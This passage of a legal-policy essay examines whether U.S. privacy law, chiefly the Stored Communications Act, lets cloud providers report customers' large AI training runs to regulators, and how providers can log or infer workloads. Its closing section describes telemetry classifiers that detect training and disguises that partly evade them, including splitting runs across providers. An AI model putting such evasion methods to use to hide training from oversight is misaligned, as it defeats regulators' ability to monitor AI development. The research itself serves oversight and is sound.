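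The most sensible reading is probably that a provider serves the public if it offers a type of service to any suitable buyer, even if each buyer negotiates its own terms. A specialist chip renter with 20 customers and a sales page would qualify. A company that builds a data centre for one tenant, as Anthropic's partners will under its leasing programme, may well not qualify. SpaceX falls between these cases. It built its clusters to train its own models and rents part of them to Anthropic, which looks more like a private arrangement than a service offered to the public. If it started advertising capacity to others, it would be much harder to argue that it did not serve the public.

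Because "to the public" is part of the definition of a remote computing service, a landlord that does not serve the public is not one. Section 2702 would not stop it from volunteering its tenant's records to BIS, and section 2703 would not limit how BIS could demand them, unless the landlord also counted as an electronic communication service. The protection could therefore be weakest for the largest customers. This reading would not have saved the 2024 proposal, which also covered ordinary cloud companies, but it might support a narrower rule for clusters with a single tenant. The authority for this reading is thin, however, because *Andersen* is the decision of one trial judge, who noted that no earlier case had interpreted the word "public."

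### Renting whole machines

Another possible objection is that renting someone a machine is different from providing a data processing service. In a typical IaaS deal, the provider supplies the machines and the customer decides what to run on them.

The objection has some basis, because the SCA does not define "processing services". Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, propose adding a definition to reflect how modern systems work, which suggests they see some room for doubt. The law on foreign intelligence surveillance may also support the objection. Its definition of a covered provider in the U.S. Code lists remote computing services separately from any other service provider with access to equipment that could transmit or store communications. Congress added that last category in 2024, after a surveillance court decided that a company,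 which press reports identified as a cloud data centre, fell outside the earlier ones. Running a data centre may therefore not be enough to make a company a remote computing service.

Even so, the objection seems weak for most rented compute. The customer reaches the machines over a network, which satisfies the rest of the definition, and the provider owns the machines that do the processing. Renting time on another company's computer was already a familiar business in 1986. The Senate committee's report on the bill gave time-sharing, in which customers use a distant company's machines for their own processing, as an example of a remote computing service. A modern customer has more control over the machine than a time-sharing customer did, but buys much the same thing. The objection applies better to colocation, where the customer owns the chips and the landlord supplies only space, power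 and cooling.

Recent writing on chatbots supports the broad reading, but it mostly considers OpenAI as a provider of ChatGPT to the public, rather than as a customer renting chips. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, concludes that the SCA covers companies like OpenAI and that prompts and responses are contents. She notes that a Homeland Security agent cited the SCA when he sought a warrant for ChatGPT records, but concedes that he may have copied his usual template. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026), an account of a conference panel by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that the speakers also thought the SCA probably covered many chatbots, but accepted that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree.

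If answering a prompt counts as a processing service, renting out processors should qualify more easily. Renting out processors is at least closer to what Congress had in mind.

The government also has its own reasons not to argue for a narrow reading. Pervaiz (2026), in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, observes that the same definitions shape other powers, including foreign intelligence surveillance under section 702 and the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data a provider stores abroad. If the Justice Department persuaded a court that a cloud company was not a remote computing service, BIS would be free to collect training reports, but the department could weaken its own power to demand data from that company in criminal and intelligence cases. For the government, that risk seems to outweigh the benefit.

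### Does IEEPA override the SCA?

Salgado and Litt argue briefly that, under ordinary principles of interpretation, the SCA prevails over IEEPA, a general law from the 1970s, because the SCA is more specific and came later.

The government has a better reply than their article suggests. IEEPA expressly lets the president require any person to keep records of foreign transactions and to provide complete information about them, "in the form of reports or otherwise". The Treasury uses this power to make American companies report property that they freeze under sanctions. On this view, requiring companies to report foreign customers' training runs is an ordinary use of the same power. It is also debatable which law is more specific. The SCA covers a narrower range of companies, but IEEPA can be used in a narrower range of circumstances, since it requires both a foreign interest and a declared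 emergency.

I think Salgado and Litt still have the better of the argument, for reasons that lie in the text of the SCA.

Section 2703 lets a government require customer records "only when" it uses one of the listed methods, and a general reporting rule is not on the list. Courts also try to give effect to both statutes where they can, which is easy here. The president can use IEEPA to demand reports about foreign transactions from banks, shippers and manufacturers, but must use legal process to get a cloud company's customer records. Reading IEEPA as an override would add an exception that Congress left out. Congress considered national security when it wrote this part of the code, which has a separate section on counterintelligence access to telephone and transaction records.

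The argument from timing would fail if BIS relied instead on the Export Control Reform Act, which supports the November 2026 rule on data centres, because that Act was passed in 2018, after the SCA. BIS would then have a somewhat stronger case for requiring reports, though it would still have to explain why the SCA's words "only when" do not rule them out.

### Foreign customers

The 2024 proposal required training reports only about foreigners. Foreigners often have weaker constitutional rights against the American government, but their rights under the SCA are no weaker than Americans' rights, at least when their data is in the United States.

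The main authority on whether the law protects foreigners is the Ninth Circuit's *Suzlon Energy Ltd. v. Microsoft Corp.* (2011). Suzlon was suing Rajagopalan Sridhar, an Indian citizen, for fraud in Australia and wanted the emails in his Hotmail account. Sridhar was in prison abroad, but Microsoft kept the emails on a server in the United States. The court held that ECPA protected them, rejecting Suzlon's argument that Congress had passed the law to protect Americans. It reasoned that the law defines a user as "any person or entity" and that none of the exceptions in section 2702 mentions citizenship. It added that if only people with Fourth Amendment rights had protection, an email company would have to work out each customer's nationality and immigration status before it knew which rules applied.

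*Suzlon* concerned the contents of emails, and the court relied on a definition of "user" that applies to communication services. A court could in theory treat a chip renter's customer records differently, but the list of exceptions for records does not mention citizenship either. In 2018, Congress expressly distinguished foreigners by allowing a provider to ask a court to cancel a demand for contents if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance could break the law of certain foreign countries. Congress would have had little need for that provision if the SCA did not cover foreigners at all. *Suzlon* is especially relevant here because the Ninth Circuit, which decided it, covers California and Washington, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters.

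The practical reason has lost some force, though. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have had to find out which customers were foreign anyway.

The court declined to decide whether ECPA applies to documents stored or acts committed outside the United States. It cited *Zheng v. Yahoo*, a 2009 trial court ruling that ECPA does not cover acts abroad. An American company serving a Chinese customer from a Virginia data centre therefore has a much clearer duty under the SCA than a Malaysian company serving the same customer from Johor.

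### What a wrongful report would cost

A provider that broke the SCA by sending a report would face a civil suit. The criminal penalties in section 2701 apply to breaking into stored communications, not to a provider's wrongful disclosure of its own records.

Under section 2707, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Civil Action*, a customer or anyone else harmed by the disclosure has two years from discovering it to sue. The court can order the provider to stop, and can award actual damages plus any profit the provider made from the violation, with a minimum of $1,000. It can also award legal costs, and punitive damages if the violation was wilful or intentional. The violation must be knowing or intentional, but the provider need not have acted in bad faith. In *Freedman v. America Online* and *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless*, both discussed in the treatise chapter *Civil Violations (Section 2707)*,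 the courts explained that requiring bad faith would leave the separate defence of good faith with no purpose.

That defence could well protect a provider that was only following a BIS rule. Good-faith reliance on a "statutory authorization" is a complete defence under the U.S. Code. A customer might object that a regulation is not a statute, but IEEPA has its own protection for people who rely in good faith on regulations issued under it. Even without a defence, the minimum damages for reports on 50 customers would be $50,000, much less than the price of one day on a large cluster. The total could be higher if a customer proved a real loss, for example because a report revealed its plans to a rival, or if the provider had profited from the disclosure. A court could also add punitive damages, though it seems unlikely to punish a provider for obeying a federal rule.

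A person harmed by a wilful violation can also sue the United States for at least $10,000 plus costs, but must first make a claim to the agency. Officials who followed a published rule would probably not count as acting wilfully.

So the damages are probably not much of a deterrent. The greater risk to a reporting scheme is that a provider or customer would ask a court to strike the rule down before anyone files a report. Providers would have good reason to sue, since they would otherwise have to choose between IEEPA penalties for not reporting and SCA lawsuits for reporting.

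### State governments

The SCA defines a governmental entity as an agency of the United States, a state or a political subdivision of a state. A state reporting scheme therefore faces the same ban as a federal one, and a state has no equivalent of IEEPA to invoke against the ban. The definition doesn't include foreign governments, so the SCA seems to leave an American cloud company freer to tell the European Commission about a customer than to tell the Commerce Department or the state of California.

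Under California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, for example, cluster operators would have kept records on their large customers and given them to the state's attorney general on request. Keeping the records would have been lawful, but handing them over on request would have been unlawful unless the customer had consented or another exception applied. With a subpoena, the attorney general could have obtained the customer's name, payment details and network addresses. The operator's assessment of whether the customer meant to train a covered model is not on the list of records a subpoena can obtain, so it would probably have required a court order or a warrant.

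The California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA), which took effect in 2016, binds only state and local authorities. They may not compel a service provider to hand over "electronic communication information" without a warrant or one of a few alternatives, which include a subpoena if the purpose is not to investigate or prosecute a crime. The term covers information about the use of a service, including dates, times and IP addresses, but not basic subscriber information such as a customer's name, address, telephone number, email address, length of service and the types of service used.

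CalECPA would thus have had little effect on the identity records under SB 1047, but it would probably have applied to the logs of when and from which IP addresses a customer used the cluster. Payment details and the customer's stated business purpose are harder to classify. The cluster itself is also hard to classify, because the law covers services that transmit communications or store information about them, and does not mention processing. CalECPA is broader than the SCA in that it does not require the provider to serve the public, so it might protect a developer that is its provider's only customer.

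CalECPA restricts what officials may compel, but it lets a provider volunteer information unless another law forbids it. Because CalECPA is an ordinary state law, the legislature could add an exception for training reports in the same bill that created them, though it could not amend the SCA, which is federal.

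## Could providers report under the law as it stands?

A provider could lawfully report some training runs today. With the customer's consent, it could probably report everything the 2024 proposal asked for. If the customer doesn't consent, an agency could subpoena the provider to learn who the customer is and how it pays, but probably not how large its training run is.

Section 2702 of the SCA, which PolicyRisk reproduces in full, lists seven situations in which a provider may disclose a customer's records. Two have little to do with training runs: reports of child exploitation to a national clearing house, and orders from foreign governments that have a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. In the other five, the provider has the customer's consent, needs to disclose the records to run its service or protect itself, faces an emergency, is responding to legal process, or is giving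 the records to someone other than a government.

The exceptions for contents are similar, but they don't include the one for private parties. A provider may pass contents to the intended recipient or to a company that helps deliver them. It may also give the police contents that it came across by accident and appear to relate to a crime. Apart from consent, none of these exceptions would let a provider routinely send its customers' training data or weights to a regulator.

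### Customer consent

A cloud contract could state that the provider will send BIS the customer's name, the dates and the amount of compute for any run above 10^26 operations. Nothing in the SCA stops a provider from turning away customers who refuse such a term. It is less clear whether consent is still "lawful" under section 2702 when a regulation forces the provider to obtain it.

The closest test is a lawsuit that Airbnb and a competitor, HomeAway, brought over a law New York City passed in 2018. The law required home-sharing platforms to send the city a monthly report on every short-term rental, with the host's name, address, telephone number and email address, the number of nights rented, and the fees. The platforms also had to obtain their hosts' consent, which they could do by announcing that anyone who kept using the service agreed to the disclosure.

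In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (2019), Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law while the case continued, but not because of the SCA. He called the SCA claim "colorable" but declined to find that it would probably succeed. The platforms had argued that forced consent is not real consent. Engelmayer replied that they had offered no facts showing that hosts would feel coerced. The platforms' own terms already required every host to accept possible disclosure to the authorities, and they presumably did not mean to argue that those terms were invalid.

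A Puerto Rico law without a consent clause had fared worse in court. It required sellers of prepaid mobile phones to register each buyer's name and address with a regulator within 30 days. Puerto Rico's government argued that the SCA protected only records of particular communications, such as call logs. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Telecommunications Regulatory Board of Puerto Rico v. CTIA* (2014). Judge Torruella pointed out that the SCA expressly requires a subpoena for names and addresses, and he found further support in a 1986 Senate report on the bill. Engelmayer distinguished the Puerto Rico case because New York's law required consent.

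The 2024 BIS proposal was closer to Puerto Rico's law than to New York's. It did not make consent a condition of reporting, although its definition of a customer identification program included notifying customers about the disclosure of identifying information. BIS could have followed New York's approach by adding that customers who kept using the service after this notice would be treated as consenting to the reports.

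That might not have been enough. Engelmayer was ruling on a preliminary record, and his reasoning was partly circular. Airbnb's terms allowed disclosure where the law required or permitted it, but whether the SCA permitted it depended on whether hosts had consented. A contract that names the agency and the information would avoid this problem. A broader objection is that if a government can order every company in an industry to obtain consent, the ban on giving the government customer records has little effect. Puerto Rico, for example, could have saved its register by having shops print a consent notice on receipts. A court that took this objection seriously might hold that consent is not lawful when the customer's only alternative is to give up the service.

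Consent is safest when the provider asks for it without any legal duty to do so. But then a customer with something to hide can choose a provider that doesn't ask.

Under the SCA, the relevant consent is the customer's. A company can therefore consent to the disclosure of its own records, and a foreign reseller can consent for its account with the American provider. The owners and staff whose details appear in a report are not customers, so the SCA probably does not require their consent, though other privacy laws may.

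### Why New York's law failed anyway

Engelmayer blocked the law because it probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In his view, it had the same effect as sending every platform an identical subpoena every month with no end date.

The law gave platforms no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Supreme Court had required that chance in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about police inspections of hotel guest registers. New York argued that the platforms' lawsuit provided the required review. Engelmayer answered that a challenge to the whole law would not let a platform contest a particular month's demand.

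Engelmayer also objected to how much data the law demanded. Had it been in force in 2016, Airbnb would have had to hand over data on more than 700,000 bookings, whether or not anyone suspected the hosts. The city said the data would help it find illegal rentals, but it had sent the two platforms only 15 targeted subpoenas. He was not persuaded that ordinary subpoenas had failed.

Four months later, Judge Leo Sorokin considered a much smaller demand in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of Boston* (2019). Boston wanted a monthly list showing where each rental was, whether it was a room or a whole home, and how many nights guests had occupied it. Sorokin let the city have the first two items only where they already appeared in public listings. He blocked the demand for the number of nights because Airbnb had a reasonable expectation of privacy in unpublished usage data. A cloud customer's chip-hours are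 much the same kind of information.

Sorokin thought the SCA did not protect the public details either, which is hard to reconcile with the Puerto Rico decision. Puerto Rico had argued that telephone books routinely print names and numbers. The First Circuit, whose rulings bind Sorokin's court, replied that the SCA bars providers from giving customer lists to the government even if it lets them give the same lists to private publishers.

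Training reports would be easier to defend than New York's law because they would cover far fewer customers. But they too would cover customers whom nobody suspects, and the reporting section of the BIS proposal did not provide for a hearing before a report was due. BIS could add a hearing more easily than it could exclude customers whom nobody suspects.

The New York case never reached a final ruling. A court order on Justia shows that Engelmayer paused the case in February 2020 and left his injunction in place. The parties settled that June, according to AP's *Airbnb, NYC agree to end their fight over host data-sharing* (2020), and the city agreed to amend the law. Engadget reported that the new version covered only whole apartments rented for five or more nights a quarter, and that Airbnb would share a host's details only with the host's consent. Hosts who refused would face restrictions.

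### Protecting the provider and responding to emergencies

A provider may disclose records if this is "necessarily incident" to running its service or protecting its own rights or property. A cloud company could use this exception to report someone who pays with stolen cards or attacks its network, but probably not to report a paying customer just for training a very large model.

The words about running the service could matter under the November 2026 export rule. An American cloud company may need a licence to serve a Chinese-owned customer from a data centre abroad, and its application would almost certainly have to describe the customer. The customer would normally consent to that anyway, since it wants the service.

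A government might try to extend this exception by making reports a legal condition of every large rental, but almost any reporting law could be written that way, so allowing it would leave little of the ban. Puerto Rico's phone companies also had to report their customers in order to sell phones lawfully, and the First Circuit still held that the SCA prevailed over Puerto Rico's law, though its opinion does not discuss whether this exception applied.

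The emergency exception applies only if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay". Until 2006, the exception for records required a reasonable belief that the danger was immediate. Even the current, looser wording does not fit a planned training run, which can take months and whose dangers mostly come later, when someone uses the model. A provider could report at once if it learned that a customer was training a model for a particular attack, but seeing only chip-hours would give it no basis for such a belief.

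The exception also permits disclosure but does not require it, so a government could not use it to impose a reporting duty. A national emergency declared under IEEPA, which can last for years, does not by itself satisfy the exception.

### Reporting to a private body

The SCA restricts only what providers give to governments, so providers could report large training runs to an industry association or an independent non-profit. Such a body could also spot a run split among several providers. The First Circuit observed that the SCA "seemingly" allows disclosure to private parties, but did not decide the point.

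The SCA would not stop the private body from passing the information to a government, unless the body was itself a covered provider. American agencies have used a similar gap to buy phone location data from commercial brokers.

The arrangement becomes riskier the more the government controls it. On its face, the SCA's definition of a governmental entity does not include a non-profit. But if a regulation required providers to send reports to a private body, and required that body to forward them to BIS, a court could reasonably conclude that the providers were disclosing records to BIS.

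The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the clearing house for child exploitation reports, illustrates the risk. It is a private non-profit, but in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) the Tenth Circuit held that it counted as a governmental entity or agent under the Fourth Amendment, largely because federal law gave it special duties and powers. Congress had also added an exception to the SCA for sharing customer records with the centre, which would have been unnecessary if the permission to share records with private parties clearly covered it. Congress may have been cautious, or it may have copied the exception from the list of exceptions for the contents of communications, where the centre did need one. Either way, a new clearing house for training reports would have no such exception.

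A body that providers set up, and that decides for itself what to pass on, would be legally safer but less useful to a government that wants complete reports.

### What a subpoena can reach

An administrative subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony that an agency issues under a power Congress has given it. Courts generally enforce one if it meets the statute's requirements and is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations*.

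The table compares each field in the 2024 proposal with the list of records that the government can subpoena under section 2703(c)(2). The Justice Department's *Quick Reference Guide* summarizes that list for prosecutors as "subscriber, session, and billing information".

| Field in the proposed report | Closest item on the subpoena list | What an agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and address | Name and address | Subpoena |
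| Names of the customer's ultimate owners | None, unless an owner is also the customer | Court order or warrant |
| Card, bank account or digital wallet numbers | Means and source of payment | Subpoena |
| Telephone number and email address | Telephone number or other "subscriber number or identity" | Subpoena, though email is less certain |
| IP addresses, with the time of each access | Network addresses; session times and durations | Subpoena for most of it |
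| Main type of AI chip | Types of service used | Arguably a subpoena |
| Planned start and end dates of the run | Only the date on which service began | Court order or warrant |
| Estimated number of operations | None | Court order or warrant |
| Security practices, and breaches in the past four years | None | Court order or warrant |

A subpoena therefore reaches most of the details about the customer but few about the training run. An agency might learn that a company has rented H100s since March and pays from a bank in Singapore, but not necessarily how many it rents. The list includes the means and source of payment but not the amount, so the agency could not simply infer the number from the bill.

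A court order would fill that gap, but only if the records mattered to an ongoing criminal investigation. The provider could ask the court to narrow an order for unusually voluminous records. Legal process generally covers only records that already exist, but some of the proposed fields would require the provider to estimate or to question its customer.

### Finding customers nobody has heard of

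Subpoenas work well when an agency already knows whose records to ask for. New York's inspectors could ask about a particular building because neighbours had complained, but a large training run on rented chips doesn't prompt such complaints. An agency might get a lead from an informant, a research paper or an unusual order for networking equipment, but the customers it most wants to find are probably trying not to leave such traces.

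A subpoena could instead describe customers without naming them. Section 2703 does not expressly require a subpoena to name the customer. For example, an agency could ask each large provider every quarter to identify all customers that had rented more than 10,000 advanced chips in the previous quarter. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the core group of American IaaS providers at about 25, so this would take about 100 subpoenas a year.

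Tax investigators already do something similar. In 2016, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demanded records on all American customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, because it suspected many were not reporting their gains. It later narrowed the demand to customers with at least $20,000 in one type of transaction in a year. In 2017, a federal court enforced most of the narrower demand, which still covered more than 14,000 people. But the IRS had evidence of widespread underreporting, and a special statute governs summonses for records on unnamed taxpayers. An agency looking for training runs would have to explain its purpose without alleging that anyone had broken the law.

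New York tried a bulk subpoena too. According to ShortTermRentalz, a trade publication, the city demanded data on about 20,000 Airbnb listings in 2019 and settled months later for partly redacted data on 17,500. The bulk subpoena took longer than an automatic report, but it produced far more data than the earlier subpoenas, which each covered one building or a few related ones.

The SCA also poses a problem for a threshold subpoena. A provider that names every customer renting more than 10,000 chips also reveals something about how many chips each one rents, which is not on the SCA's list of information that a subpoena can obtain. The provider could object that the agency was using a demand for names to get usage data. The agency could answer that identifying subpoenas always connect a name to some fact, such as the use of an IP address at a certain time. With an IP address, though, the agency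 usually knows that fact already. Asking for all customers of a certain type of service would avoid the objection but would produce a longer and less useful list.

### The Defense Production Act

A threshold subpoena would also need a statute to authorise it. The best candidate is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The information must be necessary or appropriate to carrying out the Act, and that work includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. BIS relied on this law for its September 2024 plan to question developers.

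A regulation requiring cloud companies to report quarterly on their customers would meet the same obstacle as the 2024 cloud proposal, because a regulation does not count as legal process under the SCA. The SCA does allow disclosure in response to an administrative subpoena authorised by a federal statute, and section 705 explicitly mentions subpoenas. Commerce could therefore probably use subpoenas to obtain customers' names and payment details, even if it could not order providers to send them automatically.

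The Act covers American customers as well as foreign ones and does not depend on a declared emergency. But an official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and establish that the government does not already have adequate data. Congress has also tended to renew the Act for only a few years at a time, though section 705 remains available for two years after the Act expires.

For foreign customers, BIS could also use its power under the Export Control Reform Act to issue subpoenas to enforce export controls. Subpoenas could help it check whether a data centre is serving Chinese-owned companies without a licence, but using them to survey ordinary American customers would be harder to justify.

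### What IEEPA lets a president demand

IEEPA lets the government demand information about transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The government can ask before, during or after the transaction, and can demand the underlying contracts and records. It could not use this power to ask about OpenAI's training runs merely because they were large.

IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "information or informational materials". The first exception does not cover commercial chip rentals, which are not personal and involve payment. The Treasury has long interpreted the second to exclude material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal. Under that interpretation, it would not cover a model that a customer has yet to train, even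 if model weights are informational material, as a developer might argue because the exception applies regardless of format. A duty to report a training run also does not prevent anyone from exporting the resulting model.

The word "indirectly" could still be a legal obstacle for the government. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington blocked Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok, including a ban on providing it with internet hosting, after finding that they probably amounted to indirect regulation of users' communications and informational materials. A cluster that serves a chatbot to the public is more like TikTok than a cluster used only for training is.

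In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The statute lets a president "regulate" imports but never mentions tariffs or duties. It does mention reports, so the ruling does not seriously threaten the power to require information. But the Court refused to read a major power into general language, which makes it harder to argue that IEEPA implicitly overrides the SCA.

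As with the Defense Production Act, the government could try to avoid the conflict by using subpoenas. IEEPA lets it compel the production of records, and the Treasury's sanctions office issues administrative subpoenas under that power. These probably satisfy the SCA, though a provider could object that the word "subpoena" appears only in the Treasury's regulations and not in the IEEPA provision that grants the power.

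### Sanctions reports as a precedent

Cloud companies must already report some customers under IEEPA without a subpoena. The Treasury's sanctions rules give them ten business days to report property they freeze, so a company that froze a sanctioned customer's prepaid balance would have to tell the Treasury whose it was. Since 2019, American businesses generally, not just banks, have also had to report transactions they reject because of sanctions, including sales of services.

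The Treasury enforces reporting duties against technology companies. In 2020, Amazon paid about $134,500 to settle alleged sanctions violations that included reporting several hundred transactions late under a Treasury licence for dealings with Crimea. But the case mainly concerned low-value retail orders from its online shop, which is not a remote computing service.

This practice offers some support as a precedent for training reports, though it is weak. No court seems to have decided whether the SCA limits sanctions reports by cloud companies. The question does not arise for reports on applicants whom the company turns away, because they never become customers. A report on a frozen account is closer to a training report, since it identifies an existing customer, but a company has little reason to go to court to protect a sanctioned customer's privacy. Sanctions reports also concern people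 and places that the government has already singled out, whereas training reports would cover any foreign customer with a large enough order.

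## May a provider log and inspect what its customers run?

A provider can report only what it knows, but American privacy law lets it learn a good deal about what its customers run. It may log how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how heavily. It also has more legal freedom to inspect customers' code and data than most customers would expect. The main barriers are its own contracts and encryption it cannot undo. But it might not need to inspect them, because in recent experiments, measurements such as power draw usually showed whether a chip was training a model.

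### What federal law allows

The Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept a communication, which means using a device to acquire its contents. Contents include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of the message. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that interception has to happen while a message is in transit, so copying a stored file is not interception.

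An exception lets communications providers' staff intercept messages when this is a "necessary incident" to running the service or protecting the company's rights or property. Scanning traffic for a regulator's benefit would be hard to fit within this exception. In 2013, Judge Lucy Koh let a lawsuit over Gmail proceed after reading a related exception narrowly. She concluded that, on the facts alleged, scanning emails to choose advertisements was not part of delivering email. Consent is a safer basis. Federal law usually requires it from only one party, though California and some other states require it from everyone.

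The pen register rules cover information about where a communication is going, such as the number dialled or the address on a packet of data. Recording this information generally requires a court order, but providers have broad exceptions. Equipment that a provider uses for billing or cost accounting does not count as a pen register. A provider may also record routing information to operate, maintain and test its service, to protect itself, or to protect users from abuse or unlawful use of the service. It may also record the information if the user consents.

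The SCA makes it a crime to break into stored communications but exempts conduct that the company providing the service has authorised. The Third Circuit applied that exemption in *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003) to an insurer that had searched an agent's email on the insurer's own system. The exemption would probably also cover a cloud company that opened a customer's stored files. Both the crime and the exemption are limited to communication services, so a company that only rents out processors may fall outside both.

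### Billing logs, network traffic and files

Billing logs are the easy case, because a count of chips and hours, like a power meter reading, reveals neither the contents of a message nor its destination.

Traffic between machines is a harder case because a provider can measure it in several ways. The total volume on a cable doesn't reveal what the data means. A log of which machine sends data to which looks more like a pen register, but a provider needs that information to keep the network running. Copying the packets to see what is in them is interception, and would need consent or a good operational reason.

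The Wiretap Act covers only transmission systems that affect interstate or foreign commerce, so a provider might reply that the Act does not protect data passing between two machines in one building. A trial judge accepted a similar argument about signals between a keyboard and its computer in *United States v. Ropp* (2004). Other judges have disagreed, and the argument looks weak for a cluster rented to customers across the country.

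Nothing in ECPA stops a provider from reading code or data that a customer stores with it. A customer who objected would have to rely on the contract, or perhaps on trade secret law. If a government ordered the provider to look, the customer could also raise constitutional objections that do not apply when a company acts for its own reasons.

### What the contracts promise

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, makes an unusually explicit promise that its own staff cannot get into customers' workloads. *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, an AWS page for customers, explains that the company designed the system beneath its rented machines to prevent such access. AWS has added these controls to its service terms, which makes them a contractual commitment. It also promises to disclose customer data to the police only under a valid and binding order, to redirect requests to business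 customers where it can, and to challenge requests that are too broad.

Microsoft and Google give similar assurances. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), an article on the constitutional objections to such schemes, finds that all three companies have policies limiting when they may access customer data. Microsoft's and Google's standard terms mostly limit their use of that data to providing what the customer ordered. But the largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, which may be stricter.

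These promises mostly concern contents, and providers keep much more freedom over usage records. Heim and colleagues found that providers already use such records for billing, marketing, maintenance, legal compliance and detecting abuse, and share some of them with other companies to prevent fraud. A provider that studied its power readings to find large training runs would probably be within its privacy policy if a law required the search. Without such a law, it would have to justify the search as maintenance or abuse detection, which is hard to do when the customer has done nothing wrong.

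Providers' terms let them investigate misuse. Amazon's acceptable use policy allows it to look into suspected violations and disable offending content. Google and Microsoft forbid customers to mine cryptocurrency without written permission, a rule they could hardly enforce without some way of telling mining from other work. But these terms don't make a large training run a violation in itself, so a provider that wanted to investigate runs because of their size would need a new term.

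A cloud provider can sometimes investigate a customer without opening its files, as Microsoft has shown. In 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. That September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company's review had not accessed the customer's content. It had relied on Microsoft's own business records, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft knew where to look because of the *Guardian*'s report. It found enough evidence in its records to support parts of that report, and it cut off some services.

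### Encryption and confidential computing

Cloud companies encrypt stored files, and customers can keep the keys themselves. If they do, anyone who obtains the files from the provider gets only scrambled data. But chips cannot ordinarily train a model on scrambled data, so the customer's software has to decrypt it first. This leaves a readable copy in the memory of a machine the provider owns.

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The hardware isolates the memory a job is using and encrypts data on its way in and out. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer requests a signed record of the software the machine has loaded. The customer checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if the software is as expected. The provider can still switch the machine off, but it cannot read the memory.

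Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer a version of this. Amazon's version relies on the company's own hardware, and Lu reports that staff doing maintenance can use only a limited set of commands, none of which gives them access to customer data.

| Information | Ordinary rental | Customer holds the storage keys | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | Visible | Visible | Visible |
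| Power draw and network load | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Detailed readings from inside the chip | Often visible | Often visible | Restricted |
| Stored files | Readable in principle | Hidden | Hidden if also encrypted in storage |
| Code and data in memory | Readable in principle | Readable in principle | Hidden |

Nvidia disables its chips' performance counters in confidential mode because their detailed readings can leak information about the data. The provider can still see how many chips are in use, for how many hours, and their power and network load, because it has to bill for the machines, cool them and connect them.

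A rule based on the size of a training run could therefore still work even if every customer used confidential computing. In that case, a rule about training data or safety tests would work only if customers cooperated by proving what they had run, or if a government forced providers to build a way around the encryption.

### Estimating the type and size of a job

Heim and colleagues propose to infer from the outside what a customer is doing, by combining the usage figures on the bill with measurements of power and network traffic and readings from each machine, such as how busy its chips and memory are. They think this is probably enough to recognise large training runs and large-scale inference (using a finished model to answer requests).

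Training and inference usually look different. A large training run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks, and the chips regularly exchange results and update the model's weights. Inference needs smaller groups of chips, and its load tends to rise and fall with demand.

Once a provider knows that a job is a training run, it can estimate the size from chip-hours. In the earlier example, 25,000 H100s performed 10^26 FLOP in 116 days at a realistic speed. At the chips' peak speed, the same 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds would yield five times as much:

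(2.5×10^11) × (2×10^15) = 5×10^26 FLOP

The invoice proves only that the customer cannot have exceeded the higher figure. Readings of how busy the chips were would narrow the range, which matters for a customer near a legal threshold but much less for one far above it.

### Tests of workload classification

Researchers had already shown that software could tell AI from other computing when nobody was trying to hide it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether software could still do this when somebody was. The study used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, taken once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, covering training, inference and unrelated work such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency.

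In 98.2% of cases, their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was being used for training. It also worked well on types of chip it had not been trained on. Taking the readings did not noticeably slow the customer's work. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari note that WAVE, another monitoring system from 2026, made jobs take at least 13 times as long because it used a much more detailed measuring tool.

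The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the half-minute windows that contained no training. At that rate, a chip that serves users around the clock would be wrongly flagged in about 88 of its 2,880 windows each day. The errors would probably cluster in a few unusual jobs. Either way, a provider should judge a customer on days of readings rather than on a single alarm.

Disguised training was harder to catch. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each one. Among disguises it had not encountered before, the classifier caught an average of 95.2% of training when the designer had not studied the classifier, and between 43% and 87% when the designer had. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, because the chips also have to work out how to change the weights. Hiding it therefore tends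 to mean slowing it down, which a developer racing its competitors can't easily accept.

The largest of these tests used eight chips, far fewer than a real cluster has. The classifier did better on groups of chips than on single ones, catching at least 99.6% of disguised training, so detection may be easier for providers at larger scale. If a developer split its training among several providers, the classifier would have to work at each one separately.

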